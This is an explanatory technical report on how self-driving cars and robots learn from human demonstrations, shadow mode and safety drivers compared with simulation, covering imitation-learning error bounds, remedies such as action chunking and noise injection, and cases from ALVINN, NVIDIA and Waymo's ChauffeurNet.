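# Learning from demonstrations, safety drivers and shadow mode as alternatives to rehearsal in simulation

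## What does it mean for a machine to learn under limited authority?

In robotics and automated driving, a machine has limited authority when it may act only within set limits, or not at all, while it learns or while engineers test it. A car may record its human driver and learn to imitate them. It may run its software silently while the human drives, give the human advice, or drive itself with a trained person ready to take over. Developers limit a machine's authority because it makes mistakes while it is learning, and a car's mistakes can kill people. The usual alternative is rehearsal in simulation, in which a developer trains or tests the machine in an artificial world before it acts in the real one.

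### One left turn and the terms it needs

Most of the difficulties appear in the unprotected left turn, an ordinary manoeuvre. Where traffic drives on the right, a car turning left without a green arrow has to cross the oncoming lane through a gap in the traffic. The taxonomy in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) covers 21 driving behaviours and assigns the heaviest safety load to this turn. Under its rules, the car may start once the signal permits, the time to collision with oncoming traffic exceeds a set threshold, and no pedestrian or cyclist is in the crosswalk it will cross. The turn ends when the car is centred in its new lane and clear of the junction.

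The gaps a turning car can use depend on other drivers. An oncoming driver may hold speed or slow down, and the turning car's software has to infer which before it commits. When this inference failed in simulated runs in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), one planner (the software that picks the car's path) ended in deadlock, and another waited unnecessarily. The paper's own planner, which probes how the other driver responds, had no collisions in 20 runs and a deadlock rate of 5%.

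Whatever method a developer uses, the result is a *policy*, a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the car observes into what it does. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes it as π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. A real car never observes the full state, so its policy works from o, the part of the scene its sensors pick up.

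A *demonstration* is a recording of what a human operator observed and did while performing the task. For the left turn, it would hold the camera images from the moment the driver stops at the line until the car straightens out, each paired with the positions of the steering wheel and pedals. Training a network to predict those positions from the images is called *behaviour cloning*. Santana notes that developers choose imitation when a good reward is hard to design or when trial and error would be unsafe. Both reasons apply to the left turn, where courtesy to oncoming drivers has no obvious formula and a mistake could cause a crash. A known weakness of the method is that small errors in the network's predictions can grow once the network is driving.

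That weakness stays hidden in *open loop*, where the system's outputs do not affect what it observes next. A policy shown a recorded left turn may output "go" two seconds before the human went, but the next image still comes from a car standing at the line. In *closed loop*, the outputs do affect the next observation. A car that edges into the junction changes the view from its own cameras, and it may also change what the oncoming driver does. A policy can match the human on almost every recorded image and still be bad at turning left, because none of those images resulted from its own choices.

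A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how the surroundings will change, including in response to the machine's own actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it alongside the policy. Leaving aside any instruction in words, a policy has the form p(a | o), an action given an observation, while a world model has the form p(x′ | x, a), the next state given the present state and an action. For the car at the line, the policy outputs "wait" or "go", while the world model predicts how the junction would look three seconds after going and, on a separate run, three seconds after waiting.

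Under Hou and colleagues' narrow definition, a generator of convincing street video qualifies only if the video changes in the right way with the action. Pan (2026), in *Imagining Before Acting*, a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that world models can fail this condition, silently ignoring actions while producing excellent predictions. Such a model would show the oncoming car slowing down whether the turning car turned or waited.

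### The degrees of authority

The table runs from no authority to driving with nobody ready to step in. The *operational design domain* in its last row means the places, speeds, weather and other conditions the developer intends the system for.

| Degree of authority | Who moves the controls | What data result | Who bears the harm if the system errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a human | The human | What the human observed and did | Nobody, since the system decides nothing (the human's own errors carry the usual risk) |
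| Shadow mode | The human | The same, plus what the system would have done | Nobody directly |
| Advisory mode | The human, who may follow the system's advice | The advice, the human's response and the outcome | The human and others nearby, if the human acts on bad advice |
| Acting under supervision | The system, until a human takes over | The system's actions, their consequences and each human intervention | Occupants and other road users, if the human reacts too late |
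| Acting alone within an operational design domain | The system | The system's actions and their consequences, with no human correction | Passengers and other road users |

A single machine can move between these degrees. *EDGAR* (Karle, Betz and colleagues, 2023) describes a converted Volkswagen van at the Technical University of Munich with four driving modes. In the first, the research hardware is disconnected and the van has only its factory equipment, which includes an advisory lane departure warning. In measurement mode, the sensors and computers run but have no electronic connection to the steering, throttle or brakes, so the team can record a human driver or run its software in "ghost mode" (shadow mode). In autonomous mode, the software drives on public roads with limits on speed, acceleration and steering rate, and a safety driver can override it by hand. The last mode removes the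 software's acceleration limits and allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but only in testing areas. The team therefore limits the software's authority by restricting both what it may command and where it may do so.

Shadow mode is safe because the software doesn't control the car, but the log therefore can't show what the software's actions would have caused. If the software would have pulled out while the human waited, the log records the software's decision and the human's turn, but not how the oncoming driver would have reacted to the car pulling out. Advisory mode is harder to classify as open or closed loop, because the human still moves the wheel, but a message that the gap is long enough can change when she moves it. Under supervision, the software closes the loop by controlling the car directly, and the log also records *interventions*, in which a human takes control from the system while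 it is acting.

Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving unit, had cars driving on their own in San Francisco in 2022. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) describes a crash on June 3, when one of these cars began an unprotected left turn as another vehicle approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. The software predicted that the other vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the intersection. The other vehicle went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car. NBC San Diego reported minor injuries.

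The account of the crash comes from Cruise, which stressed that the police put most of the fault on the speeding driver and that it knew of only one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. Cruise still reduced the fleet's authority by switching off unprotected left turns and shrinking the area in which the cars could drive. It brought the turns back gradually after a software update on July 6. Cruise's federal filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* 22E-072 (2022), covers 80 units of the driving system.

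The collision also illustrates the closed loop. The Cruise car was in the way because its own software had stopped it there. A recording of a human who drove on through the same gap would contain no similar situation.

### Why simulation became the usual answer

In reinforcement learning, the main way to train a policy by trial and error, the machine tries actions, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. To learn which gaps in traffic are too short, the machine has to try some that are. At a real junction, each of those attempts endangers people. Real hardware also wears out, needs someone to reset it after a failure, and cannot run faster than real time. In a simulator, a crash takes only a moment of computing, and the next attempt starts at once.

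*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) simulates this turn in SUMO, a traffic simulator, where vehicles travel at up to 15 metres per second and a new one arrives with a probability of 0.5 each second. Researchers can make the traffic denser by changing a number. Karle and colleagues say their own simulator can also stage hazardous scenes, and that nobody has to label its images by hand because it holds the exact position of every object. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) attributes the reliance on simulators in most of the research to the expense of real-world testing.

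SUMO runs on rules that people wrote. A world model can also serve as a simulator, using rules that a network has learned from data. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes driving models of this sort as closed-loop simulators in which a planner can evaluate an action without physically carrying it out. In *When AI & Human Worlds Collide*, Bariach calls such models a "rehearsal space" for robots, whose makers have no body of data comparable to the text and images that language models learned from.

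The objection is that a policy trained in simulation learns to drive in the simulator, and every simulator is wrong somewhere. An error in acceleration, for example, could lead the policy to accept gaps that are too short. The SUMO experiments let vehicles accelerate at up to 7.6 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car starting from a standstill would cover 15 metres, enough to clear an oncoming lane, in about 2.0 seconds. At 3 metres per second squared, it would need about 3.2. If a policy learned its gaps with the faster car and then drove the slower one, it would be about 1.2 seconds short on every turn, in which time an oncoming vehicle at 15 metres per second travels nearly 18 metres. The policy could also learn that pushing in works if the simulated drivers always yield.

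Bariach adds two concerns about learned simulators. Agents may find and exploit quirks of the simulated physics, as video-game players use glitches to walk through walls. The model also tends to lose rare events first, such as a child darting into traffic, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. Developers respond by tying their models to real data. Bariach cites 1X, a home-robot maker that feeds its world model video from its own machines. When he wrote, humans were still helping to operate those machines remotely, so some of the data used for simulated rehearsal came from robots under human control.

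### Three purposes

Developers use all of these methods to collect training data, estimate how safe a system is, and prevent harm while it operates. People often confuse these purposes, but a method that serves one well can be useless for another.

All three appear in the Cruise case. The feature that braked, which Cruise called the reflexive planner, existed to prevent harm during operation. The count of 123,560 turns was evidence for an estimate of safety. The crash gave the engineers a case they could use to improve the software's predictions. Cruise then stated that the updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision. This safety claim is about a turn that never took place, so it needs support from some kind of rerun, which the filing does not describe.

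Recordings of human drivers are good training data, but they contain none of the system's decisions, so they can't be used to estimate its safety. A safety driver can prevent harm during a drive, but the record of that drive describes the car and driver together. Shadow mode is described as both a source of training data and a form of testing. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) classes it as "virtual testing" but then describes a way of building training signals from the real surroundings and the human driver's decisions.

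World models are also promoted for both evaluating and training robot policies. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported on Ctrl-World, a learned world model for robots. Its developers found that success in the model closely matched success in the real world. They also reported that training on data generated by the model improved how well policies followed instructions by 44.7% on average. World Labs, a company that builds world models, goes further in *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026), claiming that robots can learn complex manipulation with no real-world training data and that simulation can predict which policies will succeed.

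A claim that a model can both train a policy and test its safety needs separate evidence for each use. Synthetic data are useful for training if they improve the policy on a real robot, even when the model that produced them is wrong in places. A safety estimate has to get the failure rate right, including rare failures. If the same model is used for both, a policy that has learned to exploit a flaw in the model will pass a test with the same flaw.

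A good estimate also does not protect anyone once the car is moving. Researchers at the University of York argue that a deployed system must keep checking whether its operating assumptions still hold, for instance when visibility drops, and that accurate prediction is not enough to do this.

Companies already combine simulation with physical testing. *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022) describes how Waymo, the robotaxi company, uses private tracks for basic and rare scenarios, public roads for discovery and validation, and simulation for safe testing at large scale. The practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) valued simulation for its efficiency and control, but relied on tests with hardware and whole vehicles to expose faults that appear only when the parts work together. They also went back to earlier stages as the software changed, so a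 project may return to simulation after it reaches the road.

This division of labour could be a stopgap that developers will drop once they have enough demonstrations and supervised miles. It could also be permanent, if recording, shadowing, advice and supervision supply something that rehearsal cannot, and vice versa. The question for the rest of this report is whether learning under limited authority replaces rehearsal in simulation or does a different job.

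## Why do small errors in copying a human grow?

Small errors in behaviour cloning grow because they take the car into situations that the driver never recorded. How fast they grow depends on the task. Theoretical results range from no growth to doubling at every step, and each relies on assumptions that fit some machines better than others.

### Behaviour cloning and covariate shift

Most of the theory simplifies matters by letting the policy see the full state s. Let π* be the human's policy (the "expert", who need not be especially good) and π the copy. Let d(π*) be the distribution of states that the expert visits, and d(π) the distribution that the copy visits when it is in control. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set it out, behaviour cloning chooses the policy that minimises

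E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d(π*).

Here E means the average, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how far the copy's action in state s is from the expert's. The simplest loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they match, so its average is the copy's error rate.

The developer wants a low average loss on d(π), the states the copy will reach by itself. The difference between d(π*) and d(π) is called *covariate shift*. Suppose a driver always stays within 20 cm of the lane's centre. The recordings then contain no images from 60 cm off centre, and no examples of steering back from there. If the network lets the car drift that far, its output is a guess, and a bad guess takes the car further out. A program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because its label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

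Developers can't calculate d(π), the distribution of situations the copy meets when it drives, in advance unless they know how the surroundings respond to its actions. Ross and colleagues treat that response as unknown, so the only way to sample d(π) is to run the copy. An open-loop test on recorded drives measures the copy's error on d(π*), the distribution of situations the human driver met, however many drives it includes.

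### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much the shift can cost in the worst case:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

T is the number of steps in the task, also called the horizon. J(π) is the copy's expected total cost over those T steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J(π*) is the same for the expert. The error rate ε is the probability that the copy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits.

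At each of the T steps, the copy has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. After that mistake, it may be in a state that nobody recorded, where ε does not predict its behaviour. At worst, it incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the T steps by the chance ε and by the cost of up to T gives T²ε.

The bound is tight, meaning that there are problems in which the extra cost really does grow with the square of T. No cleverer proof could improve it for every problem using ε alone. Ross and colleagues give an example from Kääriäinen, in which a network learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item. At test time, it has to use its own previous output instead. The expected number of mistakes is then

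T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

One way to derive this formula is to imagine a yes-or-no output that each slip flips. Once the output is wrong, it stays wrong until another slip flips it back. At step t, it is wrong if the number of slips so far is odd, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. Adding these probabilities over T steps gives the formula.

With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the middle term is about 453.6, so the network makes 500 − 453.6 + 0.5, or about 47, mistakes on average. The general bound is 100. A policy with the same error rate on the states it reaches itself would average Tε, or 0.1, mistakes. Measured accuracy is 99.99% in both cases.

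The average of 47 is also a poor description of any single run. The network has about a 90% chance of getting through all 1,000 steps without a slip. In the other 10% of runs, it gets nearly half the sequence wrong. A developer who watched ten runs would have a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes.

The effect of an error depends on whether anyone could recover from it. Ross and colleagues show that if ε is the error rate on the copy's own states, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. u is small for a slight drift within a lane, because a competent driver can return to the centre within a few steps. It may be very large for pulling out in front of an oncoming car. In the worst case, u grows in proportion to T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

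To get a low error rate in the states the copy reaches, the developer needs to know what the expert would have done there. In DAgger, a form of human correction developed by Ross and colleagues, the developer runs the copy and asks the expert what to do in those states.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning a long task need not take far more data than cloning a short one, although the quadratic bound suggests that it does. The paper analysed cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which developers already use widely. For each recorded action a, the loss is log(1/π(a | s)), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives that action in state s. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Minimising the total loss over all the recordings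 means choosing the policy under which the recorded trajectories, taken whole, are most likely.

Foster and colleagues count rewards instead of costs, so the copy's shortfall is J(π*) − J(π). With probability at least 1 − δ, it satisfies

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

In this formula, n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. For a class of a million policies and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 140R/n, so 1,400 demonstrations are enough to bring the copy's reward within R/10 of the expert's. Because T does not appear in the formula, this number is the same for a task of 100 steps and a task of 10,000.

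The result depends on assumptions about the expert, the policies and the rewards. One assumption is that the expert is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state. Another is that the policy class contains the expert's policy, so some setting of the network would reproduce it exactly. The policy also uses the same parameters at every time step, as in an ordinary neural network. If each step had its own policy, log|Π| would grow with T, and the result would depend on the horizon again.

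The total reward must not exceed R, however long the task lasts. A single point for completing the turn satisfies this. If the policy can earn up to a point at every step, R equals the horizon T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, which is still slower than quadratic growth.

This is compatible with the quadratic bound being tight because the two analyses start from different quantities. Ross and Bagnell start from a fixed error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues start from a fixed number of demonstrations and ask how often a run contains any disagreement between the copy and the expert. Until the first disagreement, the copy and the expert have visited the same states, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. A run that contains one loses at most R. In Kääriäinen's example, the chance of a disagreement is about 9.5%. With up to one mistake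 at each of 1,000 steps, the expected loss is at most 95, which is consistent with the 47 from the formula. Foster and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations needed to make this whole-run chance small does not increase with the length of the run.

They tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated walking machine, and on the Atari game BeamRider. As the tasks got longer, the copy's shortfall stayed level in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. But the experts were themselves policies trained by reinforcement learning, which fit the assumptions about as well as any test could. A human driver may fit them less well, for example by reacting to a siren that the cameras can't record, or by accepting a gap on Monday that she would refuse on Tuesday.

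Foster and colleagues also cover experts who vary in this way. The shortfall then shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² again.

They also prove that, under their assumptions, no method can beat this kind of cloning across all policy classes, even if it can query the expert during training. They add that the comparison could change when the policy class does not contain the expert, which is the more likely case for real drivers and networks.

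### Why continuous actions are harder

A learner can exactly match a human's decision to wait or go, but it will almost never exactly match a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate the problem with a smooth function. From n exact samples, a learner can predict the function's other values to within about 1/n, yet its expected 0-1 loss is still 1, because this loss counts even an error of a millionth as a miss. Putting ε = 1 into the quadratic bound gives T², which is useless. Foster and colleagues' guarantee has the same problem because it also relies on matching the expert's actions exactly.

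The natural alternative is to measure how far the copy's action is from the expert's. But small distances may grow once the copy is in control. Simchowitz and colleagues studied systems where one would expect them to stay small. They call a system *stable* if the effect of a nudge shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, as with a ball that settles at the bottom of a bowl. Their systems are stable both in open loop, when the commands are fixed in advance, and in closed loop, when the expert is in control.

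Even so, there are problems of this kind in which the copy's error in operation after T steps is at least about 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result applies to policies that are smooth, respond only to the current state, and have the same randomness, if any, in every state. It holds for any training method that uses only recordings of the expert. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recorded data and may also use rewards, does not avoid the problem.

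The proof uses two machines, A and B, that look identical in the recordings. Each has its own expert, who keeps that machine stable but would destabilise the other. The recordings show the machines moving along only one axis, so they don't show how either expert handles a sideways error. The copied policy still has to respond to such errors with some strength, a. For one setting of the construction, each step multiplies the sideways error by 1.2 + a in machine A and by a − 0.95 in machine B. The error shrinks in A only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in B only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95. No value of a works for both, and the recordings can't be used to determine which machine the policy is controlling.

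Both machines settle by themselves, so doing nothing would be safe in either, but a policy that did nothing would not be copying the expert. In simulations of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the error in operation rose, so choosing the version of the network with the best open-loop score would have meant choosing a bad one. Random actions did better than the learned policies.

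If the system is unstable in open loop, like a broom balanced on a palm, an error can grow by a factor of 2^T over T steps. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 reaches about 1 in ten steps. No method that learns only from recordings of the expert avoids this in the worst case, even if its policy is randomized, has a memory or reacts abruptly.

These results describe the hardest problems in a family, so errors need not grow this way in every continuous task. Foster and colleagues found no growth in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. The constructions depend on the learner not knowing the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner who knew them could reject every policy that destabilises the system. They also prove that plain behaviour cloning works if the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

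Dividing a continuous action into steps, such as whole degrees of steering, does not automatically solve the problem, because the rounding error can also grow. Cao and Xie (2026) show in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that, with the logarithmic loss, the effect of rounding grows no faster than a fixed power of the horizon T if the dynamics are stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition. Adding a model of the dynamics removes the need for the smoothness condition.

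### Action chunking and noise injection

Robotics developers were using remedies for growing errors before anyone could fully explain why they work. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two of these remedies, each of which needs a different kind of stability.

In *action chunking*, the policy observes the state once, predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before observing the state again. Feedback normally corrects a machine's errors, but feedback from an imperfect copy can make them grow. If the system is stable in open loop, the errors fade while the policy acts without feedback.

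Suppose, as a simplification, that an error shrinks by 10% per step during a chunk, and that the copy's faulty reaction at the start of each new chunk multiplies it by 5. Each chunk of 16 steps then multiplies the error by 0.9^16 × 5, or about 0.93, so it dies out. With chunks of 15 steps, the factor is just over 1, so the error grows. If the faulty reaction were ten times as strong, the chunks would need to be only 22 steps longer. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their result, the chunk length needed grows only with the logarithm of such constants, and the error in operation is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however many steps the task takes. They also assume that the policy would be stable in the dynamics it implicitly predicts, and they leave open how best to ensure this.

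In tests on a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, success rose sharply when the robot carried out somewhat longer chunks of actions. Predicting long sequences but using only the first action did not bring the same benefit. Chunking worked very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running machine that is unstable in open loop.

A later paper, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), disputes part of this explanation. It compares chunking with policies that choose a new action at every step based on an earlier state. These delayed policies performed about as well as chunked ones, so having fewer decision points can't be the whole reason for the benefit. For smooth, deterministic dynamics in general, the worst-case error of a policy with chunks of k steps still grows at least as fast as (k + 1)^(T/k). With 100 steps and chunks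 of ten, this is about 10^10, compared with 10^30 for the factor of 2^T, but a robot would be unusable with errors of either size. Zhang and colleagues' much stronger guarantee depends on open-loop stability, so a developer needs a way to check for it.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) proposes a test for individual states. The tester changes one action by about the size of the trained policy's typical error, replays the remaining actions unchanged, and measures how quickly the two trajectories separate or converge.

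*Noise injection* changes the demonstrations instead of the policy. While the expert performs the task, the system adds small random disturbances to the commands but records the action the expert intended. The recordings then show the expert recovering from small errors. Zhang and colleagues show that the error in operation then grows at most in proportion to T if the system is stable with the expert in control and both the policy and the dynamics are smooth. The system does not have to be open-loop stable. The 2^T result applies to recordings of an undisturbed expert, so the two results are consistent.

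Disturbances also produce data where they are most useful, because random noise pushes the system furthest in the directions where it is most sensitive, which are also where the copy's mistakes would grow fastest. Zhang and colleagues mix disturbed and undisturbed demonstrations, because a policy trained only on disturbed ones can miss the expert's normal path. When the noise was large on HalfCheetah, recording the disturbed action as if the expert had intended it was catastrophic. The same noise improved performance when the labels were the intended actions, and the method did about as well as DAgger on that task while collecting its data only once.

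The experts in these experiments were trained policies, so their intended actions could be read exactly, even during a disturbance. A human's intended action has to be inferred from her hand movements, which will also react to the disturbance. Zhang and colleagues warn that random disturbances may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots. Randomly jerking a driver's steering wheel on a public road would be dangerous.

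### Which assumptions fit which machine?

The results apply to different problems, so a developer has to know which problem a machine has. The table compares three cases. The entries for the car and for the decision to wait or go come from applying the conditions to ordinary driving, not from experiments.

| Assumption | Car: steering and pedals | Robot arm: target positions | Discrete decision: wait or go |
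|---|---|---|---|
| The copy can match the expert's action exactly | No | No | Yes |
| Errors fade under fixed commands | No, for position in the lane | Yes for the arm, if a low-level controller tracks the targets | Not required for the horizon-free result |
| The expert can recover from a small error | Usually | Usually | Often not, once the car has gone |
| The policy class contains the expert | Doubtful for a human | Doubtful for a human | Doubtful if the human uses cues the sensors miss |
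| Total reward has a fixed limit | Only if the score is for the whole trip | Yes, if the score is success or failure | Yes, if the score is success or failure |
| Closest result | Noise injection, away from traffic | Action chunking | Horizon-free cloning |

The arm's advantage comes from the way engineers usually control it. Zhang and colleagues explain that when a policy outputs positions for the hand, a fast low-level controller steers the arm towards them and corrects small deviations. The arm and controller that the policy commands are then stable together in open loop. The task as a whole can still be unstable, because a cup that the arm has knocked over will not right itself.

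A car with its steering wheel held still has no such tendency to return. At 15 metres per second, a heading error of one degree carries it sideways by about 26 cm every second, or about a metre in four seconds. This drift grows steadily, much more slowly than in the exponential worst case, but the chunking guarantee requires errors to fade, and this one doesn't. If the policy outputs a path and a separate controller keeps the car on it, the car behaves more like the arm.

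An unprotected left turn combines a discrete decision to go with continuous control of the steering. The horizon-free result was designed for discrete decisions like this one, but it limits only how often the policy chooses wrongly, and a single wrong choice can ruin the whole turn. Steering errors can be corrected on the way through the junction if the policy has learned how. Engineers can measure how their own car responds to the wheel and rule out policies that would make it unstable, but they don't have comparable knowledge of how an oncoming driver will respond when the car edges into the junction.

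## How far have human demonstrations taken cars and robots?

Training on human demonstrations has produced cars that can follow a highway for hundreds of kilometres and two-armed robots that can fold laundry. Developers of the driving systems also had to supply examples of recovering from errors, which careful drivers rarely provide, and later had to add penalties for crashes that did not appear in the recorded driving.

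### ALVINN and the shifted road

ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University, is an early landmark in learning to drive by imitation, but Pomerleau (1989) first trained it in simulation, on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. Collecting real pictures of enough roads in enough conditions seemed too difficult. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

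In a later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reported two problems with the artificial pictures. They took about six hours of computing to generate, and when the artificial roads curved less than the test road, the network drove badly on sharp bends. He therefore switched to training the network on camera images while a person drove the van.

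Pomerleau's software supplied the missing examples of steering back to the middle of the road by shifting each image sideways in steps of 25 cm, seven to the left and seven to the right, and adjusting the steering direction to match. Each image became 15 training examples, showing the road from up to 1.75 metres off course. He also kept a pool of 200 examples and mostly discarded the ones the network already predicted well. Otherwise, training on a long straight stretch would have made the network lose its ability to take curves.

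After training on about five minutes of human driving at 4 mph, the network could drive at up to 20 mph, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had not been trained on. Its runs covered up to half a mile and ended at the end of the road or at a difficult intersection.

### NVIDIA's side cameras

Later developers kept Pomerleau's plan but replaced his network, which had about 5,000 adjustable weights, with much larger ones. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network at the chip maker NVIDIA, with about 250,000 weights, that turned the image from one front camera into a steering command. The team collected about 72 hours of driving in several American states and in all kinds of weather, and trained the network only on the parts where the driver stayed in a lane.

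Two extra cameras, one on each side of the windscreen, recorded what the centre camera would have seen if the car had been further to that side. Software generated the views in between, and views from a car pointing in the wrong direction. Each altered image came with a steering command that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. The software treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted trees and other cars, but the network still learned from these images.

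The rotated views were essential. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, recall that the team first tried its network on a small wheeled robot, which drove along an off-road path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. It had learned to recover from being too far to one side, but not from pointing the wrong way. The robot stayed on the path once the team added rotated images to the training data, without collecting any new demonstrations.

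On a typical drive in New Jersey, the 2016 car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. In its simulator, the team assumed that each human takeover lasted six seconds. If takeovers on the road lasted as long, 98% would mean about 12 an hour. By mid-2020, a later version averaged about 500 km of highway driving per takeover, using one camera and no maps, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The two figures come from different roads and measure different things, so they don't give a rate of improvement.

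The system remained sensitive to changes in its surroundings. For a demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, the team trained the network on recordings of the course made during an unusual spell of rain. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it no longer stayed in its lane after the organisers changed the fences and banners. Retraining on new recordings from the site fixed both problems. Training on shifted and rotated views prepares a network for its own steering errors, but not for changes to the surroundings made after the recordings.

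### ChauffeurNet's artificial crashes

In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) used about 60 days of continuous driving, 20 times as many hours as NVIDIA had collected in 2016. They also made the network's task easier. A separate perception system turned the sensor data into a simple overhead map with other vehicles drawn as boxes, and a controller worked out how to steer along the path the network produced. Even so, plain behaviour cloning was not good enough. The car would get stuck behind a vehicle parked on a narrow street, or hit it, when it could have gone around.

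Bansal and colleagues' first remedy was a more general version of the shifted view. They moved the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the driver's actual route. They deliberately kept the altered paths that ran into other vehicles or off the road. In training, they gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the network would not learn to drive erratically.

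The second remedy added penalties to the imitation loss. For each future moment, the network predicts B(x, y), the probability that its car will cover a given point on the map. Obj(x, y) is 1 if another road user is at that point and 0 if not. The collision loss is the average of B(x, y) · Obj(x, y) over the map, so it rises when the car's predicted position overlaps another road user. On ordinary recordings, this loss soon falls to almost nothing, because the human driver never hit anything and the network has learned to stay close to the human's path. The altered paths that end in collisions keep the loss useful throughout training. A similar loss penalises leaving the road.

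The team tested several versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. When the car started off course on a bend, plain cloning never recovered. Adding the altered paths let the car recover in the half of the variations with lower starting speeds. The final version, which also had the penalties and ignored the imitation loss on a random half of the examples, recovered in all of them. In the situation with a parked car, it hit the car in 10% of the variations, while the other versions hit it about half the time. It was not the best version when approaching a slow vehicle at high speed, because it sometimes tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road.

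On 10,000 recorded examples, plain cloning matched the human's path more closely than the final version did, so here too the worse driver got the better open-loop score. The final version also drove a real car, handling turns and stop signs, but Bansal and colleagues judged that it could not yet fully compete with conventional planning software.

### The brake light

Bansal and colleagues had to fix another problem before any of this worked. Their network received the car's recent path as an input, so it could learn a rule of stopping at a stop sign only when the car was already slowing down. That rule works well in the recordings, where the human has always begun to slow down, but it fails when the network is driving because nobody has slowed the car first. The team hid the past path in half of the training examples, which forced the network to rely on the sign.

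*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies this kind of error, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the human's action but doesn't cause it. In its main example, a network trained to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, learns to brake when the light is on. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard hidden, learns to brake for pedestrians.

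The mistake is hard to find in recordings because the rule is almost always right there. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and the driver brakes 60 times in an hour, for a few seconds each time. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first image of each braking, when the light is still off, and in the first image after the driver releases the pedal. That makes 120 errors in 36,000 images, so the rule is right 99.7% of the time. On the road, however, the car never brakes, because the network brakes only if the light is already on, and the light stays off until the network brakes.

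Ten times as many recordings would produce ten times as many errors and leave the accuracy at 99.7%. Only the 60 images in which the driver starts to brake show that the pedestrian matters more than the light, and such images would still be one in 600 however long the team recorded. A network might still learn from them eventually. De Haan and colleagues tested policies on simulated control tasks and Atari games, and added the previous action to their input. The policies then either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as before or never did. In Pong, the policy that was given the previous action made better predictions on new recordings but scored worse when it played.

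They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the human's behaviour better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number varied widely between runs.

Fixing this requires data in which the light is sometimes on without a reason to brake, or off when there is one. De Haan and colleagues train one network with different combinations of its inputs switched off, so that each combination gives a possible explanation of the human's behaviour. To choose among these explanations, they either ask the expert what to do where they disagree or run the policy each one produces and see which scores best. In a real car, the second option means handing control to policies that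 may never brake.

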